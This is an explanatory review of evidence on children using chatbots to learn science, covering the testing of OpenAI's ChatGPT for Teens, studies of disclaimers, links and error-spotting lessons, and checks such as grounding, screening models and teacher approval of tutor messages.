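### ChatGPT for Teens

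On 18 August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT meant to combine safety and learning. It is the same chatbot with different settings, for users who say they are between 13 and 17 or whom OpenAI's system estimates to be under 18. The learning features include Study Mode, quizzes, and reminders that direct teenagers to Study Mode when they seem to want a shortcut. Parents or teenagers can also set Study Hours, when new chats start in Study Mode. The company promises extra protection in several areas, including "dangerous activities". OpenAI says its earlier principles for users under 18 already asked for extra care with these activities.

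Common Sense Media published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* on 7 October and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk". Testers sent it more than 4,000 prompts before and after its launch. The rating rests mainly on how the chatbot handled mental-health crises, and none of the key findings concerns science experiments. OpenAI's help centre lists "viral challenges" among the topics that the product handles with extra care, but the findings include no result for them either. Of the five severe harms that the institute tests for, the closest to unsafe advice on experiments is helping a young person obtain or use dangerous substances. The rating is therefore weak evidence of whether a teenager would get safe advice on kitchen chemistry.

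OpenAI's announcement does not fill this gap. It mentions new published tests of how the company's models treat under-18s and lists areas such as self-harm, violence and age-restricted goods, but not dangerous activities.

The institute did test the learning features. Before and after the launch, testers asked ChatGPT to complete 40 assignments on each of two accounts, using a set of problems on Pythagoras' theorem and a history writing task. The table shows how often it did the whole assignment. The figures for Study Mode come from Pedro's summary:

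| Account and setting | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Age 13, Study Mode on | 70% | 18% |
| Age 17, Study Mode on | 0% | 88% |
| Study Mode off | about 80% | 100% |

The "Show me the answer" option probably explains much of the difference between the two accounts. It appeared in 43% of responses to the 13-year-old and 90% of those to the 17-year-old. With Study Mode off, the homework reminder appeared in 91% of tests, but ChatGPT then completed the assignment every time. A teenager could also leave Study Mode during Study Hours by deleting the "@study" tag at the start of a message.

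Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version behaved much like the old one, including on learning. But the table shows large changes, in opposite directions for the two accounts. The institute acknowledges that some of these changes may have come from updates to the underlying model between July and September. The assignments did not include science, and the testers measured whether ChatGPT did the homework, not whether its explanations were right.

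An OpenAI spokesperson told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that the testing does not accurately reflect how the safeguards work in practice. The company confirmed that teenagers can leave Study Mode during Study Hours, but said it had consulted education experts and teenagers and had intentionally chosen a flexible default over a lock. Its most specific complaint was that many tests took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, but this concerns alerts to parents and would not affect the homework results. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it evaluates.

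The most relevant finding for dangerous activities is that ChatGPT can be slow to switch users to its teen version, even when they say they are 13. Testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, talking about middle school and saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their stated age in its replies, but the accounts never switched. According to Fried, OpenAI says it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to switch an account, during which users get some added protection, though less than in the teen version. The seven-day test therefore can't show that the accounts would never have switched, but a child could ask about an experiment on her first day.

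The Youth AI Safety Institute found no detectable difference between the answers given to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, even when their accounts listed the correct age. ChatGPT's terms exclude children under 13, but more than half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot. If a ten-year-old uses her father's account to ask ChatGPT about burning magnesium, the account identifies her to the model as an adult.

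## Helping learners judge the answers they get

Parents, teachers and developers can respond to a chatbot's mistakes by trying to make learners better judges of its answers. Some of their remedies make learners more suspicious without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a child reads 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. These invented figures show what two kinds of remedy might do for her:

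| | Right answers accepted (of 980) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 882 | 16 | 0.4 |
| A warning that makes her more suspicious | 686 | 11 | 0.4 |
| A lesson that helps her spot errors | 882 | 10 | 1.3 |

Because of the warning, she rejects five more wrong answers but also 196 more right ones. That could be worthwhile if the wrong answers might injure her, or if she looks up everything she rejects. If she goes without an explanation instead, she loses far more than she gains.

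### Warnings and disclaimers

The easiest way to help learners judge a chatbot's answers is to add a line saying that it can make mistakes. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested such a line on 199 students in a university database course in Canada. The students answered a hard question alone, then revised their answers with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check the information.

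The tutor was often wrong about this question. On average, students lost 0.10 of a mark out of 1 after consulting it, yet became more confident in their answers. The average loss was 0.05 for students who saw the disclaimer and 0.14 for those who didn't, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). So much of the advice was poor that students would have done better to ignore all of it, so the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer helped them tell good advice from bad. Some students didn't want to judge the advice at all, and one asked for a guarantee that any mistakes would count against the tutor.

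A later experiment mixed good and bad advice in equal amounts. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 American adults to answer two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. On the logic questions, a disclaimer made them more likely to follow good advice and less likely to follow bad advice. It brought no such improvement on the jar estimates. One possible reason is that a careful reader can find the flaw in an argument by rereading it, but can't count beans that are hidden from view. Similarly, a beginner often can't judge whether an explanation of why it rains is true just by rereading it.

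Warning children that a tutor can make mistakes can change what they do, even when its hints contain no errors. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports a study of 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised pairs of equations with two unknowns, using a program in which a cartoon fox offered hints. One group read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance, while the other read only that they should read its messages carefully. The program was otherwise identical, and the hints, which the developers had written in advance, contained no errors.

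The warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group. The groups did not differ detectably in error rate or time taken. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may have led pupils to ask for another hint to clarify one they doubted, or may have made them less sure of themselves. Either way, another hint from Maddox is not an independent check. The effect on learning is unknown because class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test. The program also made no errors, so the study could not test whether a warning helps pupils find them.

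Explaining the reasons for a warning may not help much either. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, had 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school solve eight maths puzzles with suggestions from GPT-4o, half of them wrong. Some pupils first read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, which took them about four minutes. The others read only a short general introduction:

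| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.7 |
| Text about ChatGPT's limits | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.4 |

Pupils given the text accepted fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. The fall for wrong ones could easily be chance, but the fall for right ones was statistically significant. The d′ values, calculated here from the group averages, suggest that the text made pupils no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, though the sample is too small to show that it made them worse. Across both groups, pupils rejected wrong suggestions 69 times, and in 47 of those cases they then picked another wrong answer.

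Studies of other tasks have had similar results. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less and less reliable. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were less accurate when it was wrong, but not when it was right. People who knew more about how chatbots work were more accurate when the answers were wrong, but this correlation doesn't show that teaching people about chatbots would make them more accurate.

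Learners can also be too suspicious of chatbots to begin with. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT for quizzes, found that students answered wrongly after ignoring a correct suggestion in 46 attempts and after following an incorrect one in 13. These counts don't show that the students were poor judges, because a chatbot that is mostly right gives them more chances to make the first mistake. But a general warning about chatbot errors could lead students to reject more correct suggestions.

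Making people care about being right is not enough. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, researchers paid people for accuracy on questions that their AI model usually got wrong. Accuracy rose from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% that people without AI reached.

### Doubt that never varies

A chatbot can say in its answer that it may be wrong. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had people learn a science, technology, engineering or maths topic with a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. The learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. The researchers conclude that learners need a more credible signal of uncertainty, and help to stay engaged in learning when they stop using the chatbot.

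Constant doubt is a poor signal because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Suppose a share e of all answers is wrong, and the chatbot expresses doubt in a share a of its wrong answers and a share b of its right ones. The chance that a doubtful answer is wrong is

ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

If a chatbot expresses doubt about every answer, its doubt doesn't help a learner tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose instead that 2% of its answers are wrong, and that it expresses doubt in 60% of the wrong answers but only 5% of the right ones. An answer given with doubt then has a 20% chance of being wrong, and one given confidently has less than a 1% chance, so a learner with little time would know to look up the doubtful answers first.

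A disclaimer shown under every answer can still teach a child something the first time she reads it. If she thought chatbots were never wrong, she learns that they sometimes are, which may make her more cautious about everything. The disclaimer may also prompt her to reread an answer, which helps if she knows enough to find the fault. But people learn to ignore warnings that keep appearing when nothing is wrong, such as a disclaimer under every correct answer about magnets or frogs.

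Learners can doubt answers selectively only if the model has a usable measure of its own uncertainty. In an experiment with logic questions and jars, Bo and colleagues coloured words pink if the model had given them a low probability and red if the probability was even lower. This made people less likely to follow bad advice on the logic questions, but did not reliably help them tell good advice from bad. One difficulty is that a model might split its probability between "drops" and "droplets", making both look doubtful even though either would be right.

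Learners also need to interpret words that express uncertainty correctly. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, reports that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80%, while people take it to mean about 65%. A learner could therefore doubt a sound explanation more than the model's estimate warrants.

### Links and contradictions

Links to sources can help because their contents differ between right and wrong answers. If a chatbot says that clouds are vapour and the linked page says droplets, the learner has found a reason to doubt it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this on 308 American adults. The researchers took yes-or-no and either-or questions from National Geographic children's books, including several on biology, and kept those that fewer than half of people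 got right unaided. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, some with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The last column is worked out from the other two:

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
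| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Without links, d′ was negative because the researchers had chosen questions whose wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Links alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, whereas a general loss of trust would have lowered both. Adding an explanation weakened the benefit of links, perhaps because people who had already read a good reason saw less need to look further.

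The improvement was still small, and people agreed with about two thirds of the wrong answers even when those answers were shown with only links. Most people, 189 of the 308, never clicked on a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with.

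The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. But a chatbot's links don't always support its statements, and a bad link might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy. The experiment did not include children, and a ten-year-old may struggle to read a page written for adults.

Kim and colleagues also looked at contradictions, which a beginner can find without knowing the subject. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 430 million for South America and 213 million for Brazil, or about half. Another claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The two groups of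 explanations answered different questions, which may account for some of the gap. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so it is unclear whether one would also have made people less likely to agree with them.

Most people agreed with the wrong answer even with the conflicting numbers in front of them. Shorter replies may make such conflicts easier to see. Li and colleagues found that learners were better at detecting errors with logical fallacies when the chatbot was less wordy. Suppose a chatbot says that summer comes when the whole Earth is closest to the Sun, and adds that Australia has winter at the same time. A child is more likely to notice the conflict if the two statements are next to each other than if 300 words separate them.

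Shorter answers are less likely to help learners notice a false statement when nothing else in the answer contradicts it, as with "clouds are made of water vapour". Learners need another source to catch such an error, and the less wordy chatbot did not lead people to use other resources more. Kim and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights contradictions so that learners don't have to look for them, but they did not test it.

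### Lessons in questioning answers

The best test on children learning science comes from a French middle school. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models generate text and why a fluent answer may be wrong or incomplete, described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. The pupils discussed typical faults in answers as a class. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a question would get a useful reply, tried it on a model, judged the result and improved the question. The practice did not include the science problems used in the later test.

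Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not worked on six science problems, mostly with GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested question for the model, either precise or vague, as in the earlier French study of ChatGPT 3.5:

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested question when it was vague | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used the suggested question when it was precise | 74.4% | 79.2% |
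| Asked a follow-up after using a vague question | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils turned down vague questions more often than the other pupils did but used precise ones about as often, so they had not just become more suspicious. Their judgements of whether the model's replies were correct also depended more on whether the question had been precise (p = 0.012). Their d′ for choosing between precise and vague questions was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other pupils, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.15). The clearest change was that workshop pupils were twice as likely to ask for more after a poor reply.

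The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable and had no measure of earlier science ability, so the workshop classes may have been stronger from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were less keen than the rest, their absence would have inflated the workshop group's results. The pupils also had the model's help throughout, so the scores don't show what they learned.

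The workshop helps pupils more with incomplete answers than with false ones. The vague questions tended to produce generic replies, which a pupil can recognise by comparing them with her task. Clerc and colleagues say their study did not cover checking facts against outside sources or noticing sycophancy. A pupil who has learned to ask "is this all I need?" may still accept a detailed, confidently worded explanation of the seasons that gives the wrong cause.

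Advice for parents deals more directly with false answers but has less evidence behind it. *Helping kids question what AI tells them*, a tip sheet from the American think tank Brookings, suggests an activity for children aged 10 to 14. Parent and child ask a chatbot a factual question, such as how photosynthesis works, then find at least one credible source that confirms the answer. Brookings reports no test of the activity. The tip sheet also recommends that children check three other reliable sources before using information from AI. A child who asked five questions a day would have to consult 15 sources, so she would need a way to decide which answers to check.

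### Exercises in finding errors

Ordinary use gives learners little practice at judging answers, because nobody tells them afterwards which ones were wrong. A teacher can provide that feedback by handing out answers that contain known errors, asking students to find them, and then going through what they missed with the class. Dahlkemper and colleagues propose using ChatGPT's answers to physics questions this way, with students examining how correct and complete each one is.

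The power-engineering class in *VArsity* did such an exercise, and seven of its 30 students found none of the three errors. Their teachers analysed the results afterwards and had no comparison group, so the results show how hard the task was but not whether it made anyone better at it. Students who miss the errors may also remember the wrong solution, so the teacher has to make sure that everyone sees the correction.

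Developers can build errors into a tutor for students to find. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor with two modes. In one, the student writes code and the model replies with questions and hints. In the other, the student gives instructions and the model writes code that deliberately contains subtle mistakes or leaves out steps. Programming suits this design because students can run the code to see whether it works. A science version would need a similar test, such as a prediction students can check by putting a bottle of water in the freezer.

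Teachers have begun to use chatbots' false answers in school lessons. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025) studied Greek high-school students who took a structured course, which included responding to ChatGPT's false statements, and answered questionnaires on their attitudes and anxiety about AI. Such questionnaires can't show whether the students got better at finding errors. No trial seems to have tested error-finding exercises with chatbots on children learning science.

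### When to bring in the chatbot

Learners judge answers better when they know something about the topic, which is a reason to withhold chatbots until students have learned the basics. Li suggested waiting in this way after the 2025 statistics experiment with planted errors, but that experiment didn't test the idea.

One study suggests that a few weeks of lessons before using ChatGPT are not enough preparation. *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* describes how Yang and colleagues taught C++ programming to 153 high-school students in Taiwan for three weeks, then gave some of them ChatGPT as a teaching assistant for three more. The students with ChatGPT ended with lower achievement and less belief in their own ability than the others. Yang and colleagues attributed these results to unclear explanations, errors and overreliance. No students had ChatGPT from the first day, so the study can't show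 whether the delay helped.

Experiments on university students have had conflicting results on whether using AI while first learning a topic does harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 211 undergraduates studied a technical topic and wrote an essay about it, some with access to AI. Those with access learned more, and a smaller gain remained after they lost it. *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* found instead that unrestricted use of ChatGPT impaired long-term retention, probably because students made less effort. Everyone in the first experiment had the same amount of study time, so they couldn't use AI to finish early, as a pupil with homework can. Neither experiment compared early use with later use.

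A learner who attempts a problem before asking a chatbot has something to compare with its answer. English primary-school children judged a robot's answers far better when they had solved the sum correctly. Science News Explores' *AI can be a helpful math tutor if used right* reports that 63% of surveyed teenagers who had taken part in an international maths contest said they would always try a problem themselves before turning to AI. These students are unusually keen, and the figure reflects only what they said they would do.

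Trying first does not reliably protect learners, though. The Canadian database students all answered alone before consulting the tutor, and on average they still changed their answers for the worse. In the experiment with logic questions, people were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always kept their own correct answers and taken the advice whenever it was correct.

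A chatbot can also give its reasoning and hold back only the conclusion. In the same experiment, some people saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, or set out a calculation without the last step. They were more likely to stick to their own answer when the advice was bad, but they took significantly longer, and on the jars they sometimes ignored good advice too. For school science, a chatbot could describe how high the Sun stands in June and December and let the child work out which month is warmer. The child would have to think about the explanation, but if it contained a false premise, she could reason correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion.

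## Checking answers before they reach the learner

Developers and schools can also try to stop errors before a child sees them. They can give the model reliable material to answer from, have a second model screen its answers, have a person approve every message, or have the model ask questions instead of explaining. None of these methods requires the child to know anything about the topic.

### Giving the model vetted material

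Grounding means giving a model vetted material to answer from, such as a textbook passage or a worked solution. This is simple in a program built around set exercises. When a pupil opens an exercise, the software adds its worked solution to the model's input, and the model generates hints from the solution and the pupil's messages.

If the child asks a question of her own, the software first has to find the right passage. A common method is to turn every passage of a textbook into a list of numbers, using a program trained to give similar lists to texts on similar subjects. The software does the same with the child's question and compares the lists by calculating

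similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the square root of a · a. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Unrelated texts score much lower. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers or more. The software then adds the best-matching passages to the model's input.

Grounding mainly prevents errors of recall. A model is much less likely to tell a child that clouds are made of vapour if its input contains a passage saying that they are made of droplets. But the software may pick the wrong passage. A child who asks why "steam" comes out of her mouth in winter could get an accurate account of boiling. If she asks about icebergs and the passage covers only ice cubes in a drink, the model has to fill the gap itself. If the textbook contains the old, incorrect map of the tongue, grounding makes the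 model more likely to repeat it. And an accurate worksheet for school laboratories may leave out precautions that a child at home needs.

The model can also misuse good material, as GPT-4 did when it rejected a Munich student's correct answer because the lecturers' solution gave a rounded figure.

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues ran the best-known trial of a grounded science tutor at Harvard in autumn 2023 and published it in 2025. It involved 194 students on an introductory physics course for life sciences students, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). The students learned two topics, surface tension and fluid flow, in consecutive weeks. In the first week, one group had an ordinary class, where students worked on problems together and got feedback from the lecturer, while the other group worked through a parallel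 lesson at home with an AI tutor. The groups swapped in the second week.

The tutor ran on a GPT model. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that the researchers gave the tutor all the correct solutions and the feedback notes Kestin had planned to use in class. They told it to write no more than a few sentences at a time, encourage students to try a problem first, and reveal only one step per message.

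Students scored an average of 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, learning gains were about twice as large with the tutor as in class, which implies that students started at about 2.8 and gained 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in class. The students also spent less time on the AI lessons.

The Harvard trial is good evidence that a carefully built tutor can teach physics, but it can't show how much the solutions contributed, because no group used the same tutor without them. Kestin gives more credit to the teaching rules, because other developers had supplied answer keys with less success. The students took the tests straight after each lesson, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. They were also Harvard undergraduates, and the researchers supervised the home sessions over Zoom. A ten-year-old using a chatbot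 has no supervisor, and the chatbot has no worked solutions to her questions.

### Having a second model screen the answers

A screening model checks an answer before the learner sees it. It receives the learner's question, the proposed answer, any vetted material and a list of faults to look for, and it generates a verdict. If the answer passes, the software sends it to the learner. Otherwise, the software prompts the model that wrote the answer to try again, or sends a prewritten message.

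Suppose a share e of the answers is wrong, and the screener blocks a share c of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones. The share of wrong answers among those it lets through is

e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a screener blocks 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, 6 wrong answers and 931 right ones reach the learner. The error rate falls from 2% to about 0.6%. But the screener also blocks 49 right answers, so only 14 of the 63 blocked answers are wrong. Replacing each blocked answer takes time and money, and the replacement may be worse.

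In *Dean of LLM Tutors*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could act as a "dean" that checks feedback on university computing assignments. Eight models gave feedback on 200 student submissions, which a model had written in imitation of real ones. Three researchers then labelled the feedback for 16 qualities. Three of these concerned false content, namely statements that misreport the student's work, contradict the rest of the feedback, or conflict with known facts. The other 13 included an encouraging tone.

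The table shows how often different judges gave the right labels. F1 is a score that combines how many faults a judge finds with how many of its alarms are correct, and a perfect judge scores 1:

| Judge | Correct labels, all 16 qualities | Correct labels, false content | F1, false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trained further on 100 labelled examples | 79.8% | 81.3% | 0.68 |
| o3-pro, with examples in its instructions | 74.3% | 86.0% | 0.70 |
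| Human coders | 78.3% | 96.3% | 0.95 |

Qian and colleagues conclude that the retrained GPT-4.1 performed at the level of human experts. That is true of the average over all 16 qualities, but both models did much worse than the people on false content, which matters most to a beginner. The human figures are rough because they come from only 16 pieces of feedback. The coders also consulted the labels of o3 and o3-pro while they worked, which probably made o3-pro look better than it was.

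The researchers then used the retrained GPT-4.1 to compare ten models as tutors. It found no false content in 200 pieces of feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, it flagged an average of 11% of the feedback for each of the three kinds of problem. This fits other evidence that small models make worse tutors. But the screener may have missed false content from Gemini, since it got nearly a fifth of the labels for false content wrong in the earlier test. All these models date from 2025 or before, and current ones would probably screen better. The researchers did not test the full cycle, in which the tutor rewrites rejected feedback, or try the system with students.

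A screener works best on faults it can find by comparing texts, such as an answer that contradicts itself or departs from the textbook passage. Ordinary software can check sums and units more reliably than a model. Popular misconceptions are harder to catch because most models learn from much the same text. GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong answer every time to each of two physics questions from Deutsch and Oca, so a second copy would probably have approved those answers. A model from another company might catch more of these errors, but its training text includes many of the same old textbooks. A screener that sees only the conversation also can't tell when a child's circuit differs from her description of it.

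### Having a person approve each message

The strictest check is to have a person read every message before the learner sees it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the British maths platform Eedi, reports a randomised trial of this in five UK secondary schools. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, who already used Eedi in class for about an hour a week.

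Pupils on Eedi work through short units of multiple-choice questions. Each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception, so a pupil's choice suggests what she has misunderstood. In the trial, pupils received help if they answered the first question of a unit incorrectly. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a hint that Eedi's staff had written in advance for the wrong option they chose, and 74 to chat with a tutor by text. For each chat, the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained further for teaching.

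LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer, the correct explanation and a description of the likely misconception. Its instructions were to ask one short question at a time and not to give the answer. One of 17 experienced teachers read each draft reply and approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw anything.

After the help, the pupil tried the same question again. If she was wrong again, she got up to two attempts at a new question on the same topic, and then she moved on to the next unit. The results, adjusted for pupils' earlier performance, were:

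| Share of pupils' attempts that succeeded | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any remaining question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The top row is a weak measure of learning, because a chat could continue until the pupil had worked out the answer to the question she was about to retry. The bottom row is a better test, since the pupil faced a new topic without help. On this test, LearnLM's pupils scored 5.5 percentage points higher than those who chatted with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 points lower to 12.4 points higher, so the two kinds of tutoring may have been equally good. Pupils who had needed no help in the previous unit scored 69.0%.

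Both kinds of chat did better than the written hints, although the hints had been vetted most thoroughly. Part of that advantage may come from how the researchers counted pupils. A pupil who cancelled a chat before it began received a hint and counted in the hint group, and pupils who cancel may be less keen than those who stay. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between LearnLM and the human tutors, because pupils didn't know which of the two they would get. But LearnLM's messages had passed through a model and a teacher, while nobody checked what the human tutors wrote on their own.

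The teachers approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, and 76.4% with at most two characters altered, usually to remove an emoji. Of the 926 drafts they changed, 44.3% needed a different pace. LearnLM tended to keep asking why an answer was right after the pupil had worked it out and wanted to leave. Another 33.6% of the changes made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% adjusted the tone.

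After the trial, the teachers checked the changed LearnLM drafts again for harmful or false content. They found no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.14% of all drafts. One draft had a question about "three numbers" when there were two. Another gave a pupil's answer as "certain" when she had answered "impossible". A third gave the value of an option as 0.3 instead of 0.5, a fourth had the wrong number in a question about the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the fifth had the Chinese word for "triangle" in an English sentence. None of the errors was a false mathematical rule.

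### Why the Eedi error rate may not carry over

The five errors are a minimum. The teachers re-examined only the 926 drafts that somebody had changed, so the count leaves out any false statement that a supervisor approved. If supervisors noticed half of LearnLM's errors, there were about ten, and if they noticed a fifth, there were 25, or 0.7% of drafts. As experienced teachers of the subject, they probably caught most of the clear errors, but people often overlook faults that appear less than once in a hundred messages. Even if they missed nothing, five errors are so few that the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.04% and 0.3%.

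Counting errors per draft also makes a model that writes short questions look more accurate, because a question like "What's 2x − 10x?" cannot be false. An answer to "Why does it rain?" contains half a dozen statements that could each be wrong. The error rate per factual claim would have been higher than the rate per message, though nobody has calculated it.

The trial took place under very favourable conditions. Each conversation concerned one multiple-choice question with a known answer, and LearnLM had a vetted explanation of it. Ordinary software, not the model, determined whether the pupil's choice was right. The researchers attribute part of LearnLM's performance to these precise inputs. A science quiz could provide much the same conditions, and physics concept tests already include wrong options based on misconceptions. Almost none of these conditions hold when a child asks a question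 of her own, such as why her breath looks like smoke.

The finding of no harmful content applies even less well to science. A tutor explaining the highest common factor will rarely have occasion to suggest something dangerous, but it could do so when a pupil asks what else she could add to her model volcano.

Because the teachers removed the errors they found, the trial also can't show how those errors would have affected pupils. No More Marking estimates that a pupil who exchanged 50 messages with such a tutor in every maths lesson would meet about 12 errors a year if nobody intervened. Only one pupil sees an error in a private chat, whereas No More Marking points out that two or three puzzled pupils usually raise their hands when a teacher makes a mistake in front of a class.

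Human approval can catch errors that grounding and screening models tend to miss, such as a misread reply or advice that is unsafe for a particular child, provided that the supervisor knows the subject and can see the whole conversation. But a teacher who shares the model's misconception will let it through. Human approval is also expensive, and few families could have a teacher available whenever a child uses a chatbot. In a survey after the trial, 82.4% of the teachers chose the ability to support several pupils at once as LearnLM's most useful feature, but a teacher supervising six conversations has less time to read each draft.

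No More Marking uses a cheaper compromise in its work on pupils' writing. It couldn't get models to write precise questions about individual errors reliably enough, so it uses AI for general advice on content, where mistakes are less likely, and has people write sets of multiple-choice questions on technical points. The software assigns these sets based on each pupil's overall score. The questions are safe to reuse, but they may not address a particular pupil's mistake.

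### Asking questions instead of explaining

A tutor that asks questions has fewer opportunities to say something false. If a child thinks that ice takes up the same space as water, the tutor can ask what would happen to a full bottle of water in the freezer. The tutor makes no claim, and the child can find the answer by trying it with a plastic bottle. *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving* (Wang, Arens and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tutor for introductory university chemistry, which helps students plan how to solve a problem without giving them the solution.

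Questions can still contain errors. "Why does ice take up the same space as water?" teaches the misconception as effectively as a statement would, and LearnLM made a small error of the same type when it asked for "those three numbers." A tutor also has to judge the child's reply, and the Gemini tutor in the German programming lessons, which was told not to reveal solutions, often missed the children's errors. And a child who has never heard of condensation can't produce the idea in response to a question, so someone eventually has to explain it.

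Tutoring by asking questions also depends on learners answering them. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined more than 9,000 chats to see how often they do. The language model GPT-5-mini scored each exchange on how far the student took up the tutor's hints and questions. Scores ranged from −1, when the student ignored them and set the direction, to +1, when the student followed them fully. Two people reviewed a sample of the scores and agreed with about 79% of them.

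Some of the chats came from four collections of model tutoring conversations that researchers use to test AI tutors. Average uptake in each collection was between 0.59 and 0.80, and in several of them a language model had played the student. The other chats came from real students. Uptake was 0.30 with a chatbot that guided university students through science and engineering problems, and 0.36 with one that helped students revise English essays. It was 0.68 in a set of maths chats from Khan Academy, but the set's makers had selected these as good examples. Uptake was about zero with two chatbots that did not try to guide students.

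In one of the science and engineering chats, the chatbot gave hints until the student demanded the answer, then provided it. This removed any protection its questions had offered against false statements. Neagu and colleagues argue that ignoring a tutor's questions isn't always bad for learning. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer, and one who changes the subject may know best what she needs. Students' uptake was only weakly related to how much guidance a chatbot gave, so adding more questions would probably not have solved the problem.

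### What recent trials say about structure

The largest trial of an AI tutor in ordinary schools found the same reluctance. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. In randomly chosen year groups, pupils who were behind in maths spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gave hints and questions but not answers. In the other year groups, similar pupils had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software.

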